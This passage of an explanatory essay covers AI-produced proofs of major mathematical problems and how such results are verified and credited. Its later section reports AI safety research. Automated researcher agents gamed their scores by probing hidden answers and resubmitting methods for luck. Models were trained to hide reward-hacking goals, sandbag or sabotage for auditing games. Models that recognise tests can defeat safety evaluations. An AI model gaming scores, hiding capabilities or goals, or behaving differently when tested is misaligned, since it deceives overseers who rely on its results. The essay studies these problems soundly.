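which is impossible, because the empty set has no members. The argument covers both programming mistakes in the checker and possible flaws in Lean's logic. Con-leche is also fast. It checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The guarantee depends on some assumptions, which de Moura (2026) sets out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The set theory has to be consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. To reduce that risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust and used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The translation, con-ron, uses a different compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug. A user can now check a proof with all the kernels that come with Lean using one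 command.

Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision, so the same model produced both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. Relying on con-leche alone would be worrying, but Lean's own kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, which have other authors, all accepted the Riemann proof. The verdict would be wrong only if the proof exploited a flaw in every one of these checkers, which is extremely unlikely.

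### What people still have to judge

No checker can verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people have to judge that. In Rute's discussion, Boris Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to deceive.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its formal statement is one line long and uses definitions that experts had already reviewed. Almost 11 months before the proof appeared, Elliot Glazer wrote in the same discussion that people had thoroughly scrutinised the statement.

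Timothy Chow pointed out that it is much harder to check a formal theorem that comes with an ordinary research paper. No agreed formal statement exists, so a referee has to compare the code with the paper's own wording. The two can differ a lot, as OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows. Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

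Questions with an open-ended answer may also need a person's judgement. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the solver has to fill in a statement *S* and prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when *S* does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a person, for every challenge of this kind.

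Some statements are too long for anyone to check at a glance. Mathlib doesn't yet have all the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and a recent attempt to state it took more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI agents write. According to the Lean FRO, AI reviewers decide what goes into that library. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

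Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that its system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and should have been impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove. Someone still has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

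## Whether a correct proof must also be new, credited and understood

On 4 December 2026, two weeks after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". The institute did not question the proof's correctness, but it did not award its million-dollar prize. It acknowledged that its rules were written when formal verification was far less developed, but said their principles, which concern understanding as well as correctness, still hold.

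A proof checker tests whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result is new, whose ideas it uses or whether anyone understands it. Mathematicians used to judge all of these together, because a referee had to read the whole paper anyway. AI systems have now produced results that meet some of these standards and fail others, so people have had to decide which ones a solution must meet.

### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

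The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out how a solution can win one of its prizes:

1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute publishes the solution.
2. Mathematicians examine it for at least two years.
3. The institute decides whether the solution has won general acceptance. It may consider articles, books, conferences and other awards.
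4. If the institute thinks the solution merits a closer look, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area.
5. The committee reports, and the institute decides whether to award the prize and to whom.

Nobody can apply for the prize, and the institute doesn't explain its decisions. It can relax its requirements for the journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.

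Only one proof has won a Millennium Prize. Grigori Perelman posted three papers online between November 2002 and July 2003, which together proved the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about which three-dimensional spaces are really spheres. He never sent them to a journal. The papers were terse, and by 2006 three teams had written long accounts that filled in the details. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded the prize in March 2010, more than seven years after the first paper. Perelman turned it down, saying that Richard Hamilton, who had introduced the method behind the proof, deserved as much credit.

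Mathematicians became sure of Perelman's proof by coming to understand it, so the long wait helped with both. They had good grounds for certainty about the Riemann proof within a day, and a two-year wait will probably make them little more certain, though it could give people time to work out why the proof works. Alpöge published code and a four-page note rather than a journal article, so the institute must either wait for an article or relax its conditions. Either way, the earliest it could award a prize is late 2028.

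The rules require "general acceptance" and never mention understanding, though the institute now says that acceptance comes from understanding. But mathematicians could also accept a proof because several independent programs have checked it, and many have already accepted proofs on that basis. The institute has sole discretion over what counts as acceptance, so it can require more than these checks, but it hasn't said how it would judge whether a proof is understood well enough.

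### Two teams and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which lists four statements. A proof of any one counts as a solution. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats periodically. Under statements C and D, a flow in those same settings can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

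On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of statements C and D in the official problem description. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof 88 hours after the project began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. The proof meets the terms of the official description, but it doesn't show whether solutions can break down without an external force.

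Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results that he and Alpöge had found with several AI models, including OpenAI's. Their main result was a singularity under a smooth force in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces both results to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. They had built singularities by adding together infinitely many smooth flows. Each flow needs only a smooth force, but the sum of the forces was rough, so their solutions did not meet the prize conditions. Both AI-assisted teams seem to have found ways to keep the total force smooth. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

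The two teams disagree about how independent OpenAI's work was. OpenAI says it started on 1 September after hearing that someone had solved two prize problems, a rumour it later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster had kept his drafts in OpenAI's coding tool and asked whether the company's model had trained on them, though he said he did not know and was accusing nobody. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The accounts of their private talks about credit also conflict. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied trying to exclude the mathematician and apologised for one remark.

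Outsiders can compare the published proofs, which OpenAI says differ significantly. But they can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so only the company could find out whether the drafts influenced its model. Critics of AlphaChip similarly couldn't inspect Google's private chip designs.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) followed three days later. The institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised updates from a "deliberately unhurried" process. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, but the institute can choose whom to honour without a claim. Under its rules, the institute should also consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. It may include those people in the award, a provision that fits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa very well.

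The race also made the results harder to understand. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by 22 August and wanted more time to make it readable. They published early when word of their progress reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. This is fairer than giving priority to whoever announces first without a proof, but it removes much of the incentive to write clearly, since mathematicians who wanted credit used to have to convince other people.

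### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory is the basis of physicists' account of the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate with it successfully, but mathematicians had lacked a rigorous construction of the quantum version in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The prize problem, officially described in Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, is to prove that the theory exists and has a mass gap. A mass gap means that the lowest possible energy and the next one differ by at least some fixed amount, so the theory has no particles of arbitrarily small mass.

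In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. That is half of the prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of outside experts. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI asked such committees to understand and verify a proof, explain it, check what it draws from earlier work and decide how to publish it. The physicist David Gross chaired the five-member Yang–Mills committee, which included Arthur Jaffe, co-author of the official problem description. Jaffe has worked for decades on constructing quantum field theories, so he is well placed to judge who deserves credit but perhaps not entirely disinterested.

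The committee reported its findings on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard part is telling whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim. The committee found this theorem "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory, because a simpler theory might also satisfy it. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

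This is good evidence that existence has been proved, and it shows why outside experts were needed even with a valid Lean proof. The failure to give credit doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it makes it harder to tell how much the AI contributed, which many people want to know when a company announces such a result.

The committee's decision to withhold the proof during its review was more controversial. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that mathematicians were pressing for its release, and that the committee hoped to publish the Lean code first and 1,147 pages later. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because the proof can then come out with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they conceded that the group applying such a policy should not set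 it. They released everything else they had, marked it as unassessed, and said they would not withhold anything more until physicists had discussed the matter openly.

CASP also withholds information, but everyone knows the deadlines beforehand, and the secrecy keeps the test blind. Secrecy helped the Yang–Mills review much less. The committee could have written its stronger tests while other people read the code, as happened with the Riemann proof. The best reason for a delay is that a company's announcement reaches the public long before any correction does, and a committee with a fixed deadline could address that problem.

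### Erdős problems that already had answers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues these problems, hundreds of which were posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten problems. His site had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

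The answers were correct, and finding the papers was useful because some were obscure and Bloom had missed them. The error was about novelty, as with A-Lab's materials, and the cause was similar. Someone had treated absence from one database as proof that nobody had done the work.

Bloom warns on his site that a problem's status reflects only what he knows and that the literature may already contain a solution. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to the problems. As of early 2026, it separated AI solutions with no known precedent from those that turned out to have one, and it listed literature searches and formalizations of known proofs separately. It also marked whether each solution was full or partial. This sorting makes it much harder to present a search result as a discovery. The "no known precedent" category is provisional, because someone might still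 find an earlier solution in the literature.

OpenAI handled a later Erdős problem much more carefully. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a square grid. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Tech Jacks Solutions contrasts this with October 2025, because this time experts from several institutions reviewed the proof and nine mathematicians published a companion paper. Bloom, who had corrected the earlier claim, helped verify this one. The exact rate at which the maximum number of pairs grows is still unknown.

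### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made understanding a practical condition for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. They were also worried about volume, because they expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. The public list shows that STOC received 1,665, even with the new rules.

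Each author may appear on at most five papers. Authors must be human, give their names and post their papers publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how. The organisers hope that public papers will let reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality.

Every paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for the context, the key ideas, and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper solely because the talk is poor. This is in tension with the organisers' assurance that they are mainly evaluating the paper.

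The video is a weak test of understanding, since an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and a nervous speaker who understands the work might present it badly. A short live interview would be a stricter test because the author couldn't prepare for every question, but it would take far more of the reviewers' time. The organisers call the rules experiments and plan to revise them.

STOC has a good reason to require understanding, regardless of what counts as a solution. A conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other, and a speaker who can't explain a theorem doesn't help them do that, even if the theorem is true and important.

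### Is understanding part of the solution?

The best argument that a proof must be understood starts from why mathematicians pose problems. Most number theorists already believe the Riemann hypothesis, and many papers simply assume it, so learning that it is true would surprise few of them. They want a proof largely because they expect it to contain ideas they can use elsewhere. The Clay Mathematics Institute says it intended its problems as a focus for deepening human understanding. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture provided such ideas. When a reader of Fortnow's blog asked whether Perelman had advanced science or just solved a problem, another replied that mathematicians have since found other uses for his techniques for controlling Ricci flow, a method Hamilton developed. An AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain ideas just as good, but people couldn't use them until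 someone had extracted them from the computer code.

Understanding also affects whether people can safely build on a checked result. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large Lean libraries to formalize a theorem about symmetry. Someone had to judge whether the definitions meant what mathematicians intended and whether they would keep that meaning after updates. Guu calls unchecked definitions that others build on "semantic debt". A library can still compile even if its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on.

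The case for treating understanding as a separate achievement is that a theorem's truth doesn't depend on who can follow the proof. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, so is every result correctly derived from it, and mathematicians can now state those results without assuming it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, but today hardly anyone calls the problem open. An explanation can also be persuasive and wrong. According to Xena, three of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

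The second argument seems to explain better what "solved" means. If people still called the Riemann hypothesis unsolved once it had been proved, a student might spend years looking for a counterexample that can't exist. Requiring understanding would also leave it unclear when a problem becomes solved, since a few specialists may follow a proof decades before anyone else does. The first argument explains better what deserves a prize. The institute can reasonably reserve its money for a proof that people have learned from, and it could share the award with those who make the proof understandable.

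It would then need a way to test understanding, and mathematics has some good ones. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied functions that closely resemble the Riemann zeta function. One of them has much the same symmetry but also has zeros off the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them. Any valid proof of the hypothesis must therefore use some property of the zeta function that this one lacks. Someone who understands Alpöge and Claude's proof should be able to say which property it uses and where the argument would fail without it.

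## Which safety research claims can be checked against a known answer

Davenport and Heilbronn's function gives mathematicians a known answer for testing a proof. AI safety researchers sometimes create their own known answer by training a flaw into a model and then checking whether a method for finding flaws detects it.

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It produces several kinds of claims, and only some can be checked against a known answer.

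| Claim | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about AI systems is true | A proof checker | Whether the definitions fit real systems |
| A method improves some measured behaviour | Hidden test answers | Whether the method works elsewhere |
| A method finds hidden flaws | Flaws that someone planted | Whether natural flaws are as easy to find |
| A future model will behave in a certain way | The model's later behaviour | Situations that nobody tests |
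| A model lacks a dangerous property | Many tests without a failure | Rare failures, and models that recognise tests |

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a theorem about AI as reliably as one about prime numbers, but the definitions are harder to get right. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, imagines an AI giving a shopper a proof that a certain fridge is best for the shopper's long-term values. The shopper can't tell whether the proof is useful without knowing whether its assumptions about their values are correct. The Yang–Mills committee had a similar problem with OpenAI's formal theorem, but it could write stronger tests because the prize problem came with an official description. Safety researchers have no comparable description of a safe AI system.

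### Automated researchers with a score to aim for

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, so the aim is to get the strong model to do better than the weak one.

They measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If *W* is the weak teacher's score, *S* is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and *C* is the score it reaches when trained on correct labels, then

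$$\text{PGR}=\frac{S-W}{C-W}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has gained 15 of the possible 20 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.75.

In 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to nine AI agents running on its model Claude Opus 4.6. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The main task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

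The comparison isn't quite even, because the humans tuned existing methods while the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and could invent new ones. The score of 0.97 is also probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score each time, though they never saw the correct test answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between versions of a method.

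The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose. In a coding task that required them to judge whether programs were correct, they ran the programs. In a maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. CASP avoids most of this because groups can usually send only five predictions per target and get no scores until the round is over.

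Wen and colleagues tested whether the agents' ideas transferred to new problems. The best method worked on both the maths and coding tasks, while a second worked on maths but failed on coding. They then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within chance variation. They suspect they applied the method badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

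Anthropic's next experiment had much better safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small public models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks. One more benchmark was hidden from them, and the operating system blocked access to its data. Before each training run, the agent had to describe its method in writing, and it couldn't change the description after seeing the result.

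The top method for each behaviour did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the benchmarks the agents could see, the best methods closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking but only 26% for sycophancy.

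The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the participants could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI's score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods are each measured with random error, the highest score is typically more than 2.5 standard errors too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The hidden benchmark avoids the second problem because nobody used it to pick the top method.

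A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The true number could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cheating.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that AI can find useful alignment methods for problems that already have a reliable score, but they provide much less evidence about problems without one.

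### Finding flaws that someone planted

In an auditing game, organisers train a hidden goal or behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers know what they trained into the model, so they can check the investigators' findings against it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They gave a model an objective that involved reward hacking and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

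Four teams are too few to estimate the success rate well. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. If the true rate were 19%, at least three of four teams would succeed about one time in 40. The interval also covers only differences between teams. All four examined the same model, so the result doesn't show how often they would find a different flaw. The same people can't repeat the game because they now know the answer.

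AuditBench gets around this by replacing human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a public model. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They made four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in all, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

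The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. The model's type of training mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Someone who tested only the easiest type would greatly overestimate the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which type is most like future AI systems.

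A test of detection also needs models without a planted flaw, because otherwise an investigator who calls every model dangerous will get a perfect score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models in a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators. After up to 160 hours of combined work, the other team had classified one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, the same score it would have got by calling all five sandbaggers.

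A game at Anthropic had a much better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent had two hours and classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so this was an easier test than the sandbagging game. The sample is also so small that the results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29% and a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

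The AI agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The human auditor found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations.

The main objection to all these games is that planted flaws may differ from flaws that arise by accident in training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, which could make a planted flaw easier to find than one that developed gradually. But Taylor and colleagues suggest that deliberately trained sandbaggers may be harder to detect than accidental ones, which might reveal their plans in their written reasoning.

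*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours. The auditor also found one that nobody had planted, a tendency of Anthropic's Claude 4 models to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. This suggests that auditors that find planted behaviours can also find some natural ones, but their success rate on natural behaviours is unknown because nobody has a complete list of them.

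Researchers could build such a list by waiting for users to discover flaws in a released model. They could then give the original version to auditors, either people or AI systems, who haven't heard of those flaws. The audit test would still leave out flaws that users never notice. CASP similarly uses structures that become public later.

### Forecasting how a model will behave

A forecast of a model's behaviour is the kind of safety claim that most resembles a CASP entry. Someone writes down what the next model will do before it exists, and the answer arrives when researchers test it. If forecasters give probabilities, a judge can score them with the squared error

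$$(p-o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability they gave and *o* is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 90% gets 0.01 if the behaviour occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better and overconfidence is expensive.

Research on checking safety claims against known answers has barely begun. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training a model on the known failures of earlier AI systems to predict which new or rare failures will appear in the next generation. They list this as future work and report no results. Past failures would be a poor final test, because the model's training data may include descriptions of them.

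Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes a related test. If researchers can check a model's answers to physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train it on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. The result gives them some basis for predicting its performance on level 3, but they have to assume that the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2, and that the model isn't deliberately misleading them.

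An AI can predict test results accurately even when the tests measure the wrong thing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, even accurate predictions of their scores won't show whether a model is honest.

### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous property

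Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know that it will not deceive its users or sabotage their work. One clear failure in testing would disprove this, but no number of tests can prove it. At most, tests can show that the model's failure rate is below some limit.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each test, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when

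$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so *n* tests without a failure rule out any rate above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 such tests the limit is 0.1%. A model that answers ten million requests a day could stay within that limit and still misbehave 10,000 times a day. Getting the limit down to one in a million would take three million tests.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but they often aren't. Treutlein and colleagues generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. If an audit of that size found no failures and all the conversations were independent, the limit would be 0.14%. If conversations with the same starting instruction always turned out the same way, there would effectively be only about 700 tests, and the limit would be 0.43%.

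A more serious problem arises if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those. The tests then show failures at a rate of only (1 − *q*)*p*, where *p* is the failure rate when the model believes the situation is real. With no failures in *n* tests, the limit becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{(1-q)\,n}$$

If the model recognises 95% of 3,000 tests, the limit rises from 0.1% to 2%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no limit. The developer usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises, so they can't correct for it.

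Current tests are often easy to tell from real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored how hard it is to distinguish an automated audit from a real coding session. Giving the auditing system real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about this behaviour in these models, because a model that cheated only when it did not detect an audit should have cheated more in the realistic ones.

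The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. For example, Anthropic's planted saboteurs sabotaged the company's own work but did almost nothing clearly destructive on most tasks unrelated to it. A developer who tested them only on ordinary requests could have run thousands of tests, seen no clear failure and calculated a very low limit. That limit would have been correct for ordinary requests but far too low for Anthropic's own work.

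Auditing games can make absence claims more informative, because they provide an estimate of how likely an audit is to catch a flaw. If an audit detects a fraction *d* of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on a fraction *f* of safe ones, then a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

Passing an audit that catches 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm would cut the odds that a model is dangerous to a tenth of what they were. If the audit caught only 29%, the lowest rate that fits Treutlein and colleagues' three detections, passing it would cut the odds by less than a third. Even that reduction assumes that a natural flaw is no harder to find than the planted ones.

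Developers rarely rely on a single audit. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute expect them to combine many results into an overall estimate of whether the next model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. But the results can share a mistake. Suppose ten articles conclude that a model is safe, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Errors are especially likely to be shared when copies of one AI model have done all the research.

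### Is it easier to check research than to produce it?

AI companies increasingly expect to hand safety research to AI systems, because they doubt people can keep up. This would work best if people could check the results with much less effort than it takes to produce them.

Checking a solution is easier than producing one for many problems, but not all. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop. A checker can, however, insist on a program they are able to follow and reject the rest. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay makes a similar point about software. Reviewers can send back code that confuses them, so the dangerous cases are those in which the code seems correct but isn't. The commenter thinks these are rare when the reviewer is good.

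Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking some kinds of research. He now works at Anthropic, where he helps write the principles that guide Claude, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* His 2025 essay sorts research by how people evaluate it. Work that aims to improve a number, such as PGR, is the easiest to judge. Ordinary science is harder, but researchers can check their ideas with experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, is the hardest because people can mostly just think and argue, and Carlsmith observes that they often fail to agree.

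He thinks much alignment research is ordinary science, and that people have a good record of judging such work. He proposes automating this part first, then using the automated researchers to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. He also recommends examining how research was produced, not only the research itself. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one so consistent, so the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove very little. Similarly, a reviewer who has good evidence that an AI isn't trying to mislead them needs to look only for honest mistakes.

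John Wentworth thinks people will usually fail to notice what is wrong with research they couldn't have done themselves. His 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth expects people to be in the client's position when they delegate alignment research, because they don't know what to ask for or which mistakes to look for.

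Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text would normally follow such a question, so its answer had nothing to do with the plan. Nobody had thought to check for this. He expects real mistakes to be subtler and argues that trial and error can't fix a failure that nobody notices.

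In a 2024 essay, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the question of how easy it is to check solutions. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano believes that checking is generally easy, so delegation should generally work. Wentworth replies that most of the things in his own house are worse than they could be in ways that buyers don't notice, which gives manufacturers little reason to fix them. Even so, he thinks there is a real chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work to AI.

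A reply to the 2023 essay points out that if people couldn't recognise good ideas, someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. This is a good argument against the view that checking is hopeless. But people also find wrong arguments convincing, so a solution they agree on may still be wrong.

The experiments give each side some support. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But they had a numerical score to help, and they expect that if developers reward AI only for results, it will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. In AuditBench, the agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when its tools gave it direct evidence of a planted behaviour. For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for a habit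 of pleasing the user, even though summaries of the model's conversations described the behaviour plainly.

Bowkis and colleagues also caution that experience of reviewing human research might be a poor guide to how well reviewers will do with research by AI. Developers often train AI models to produce work that people approve of. Where people judge badly, this training removes the mistakes they would notice and leaves those they wouldn't. An AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

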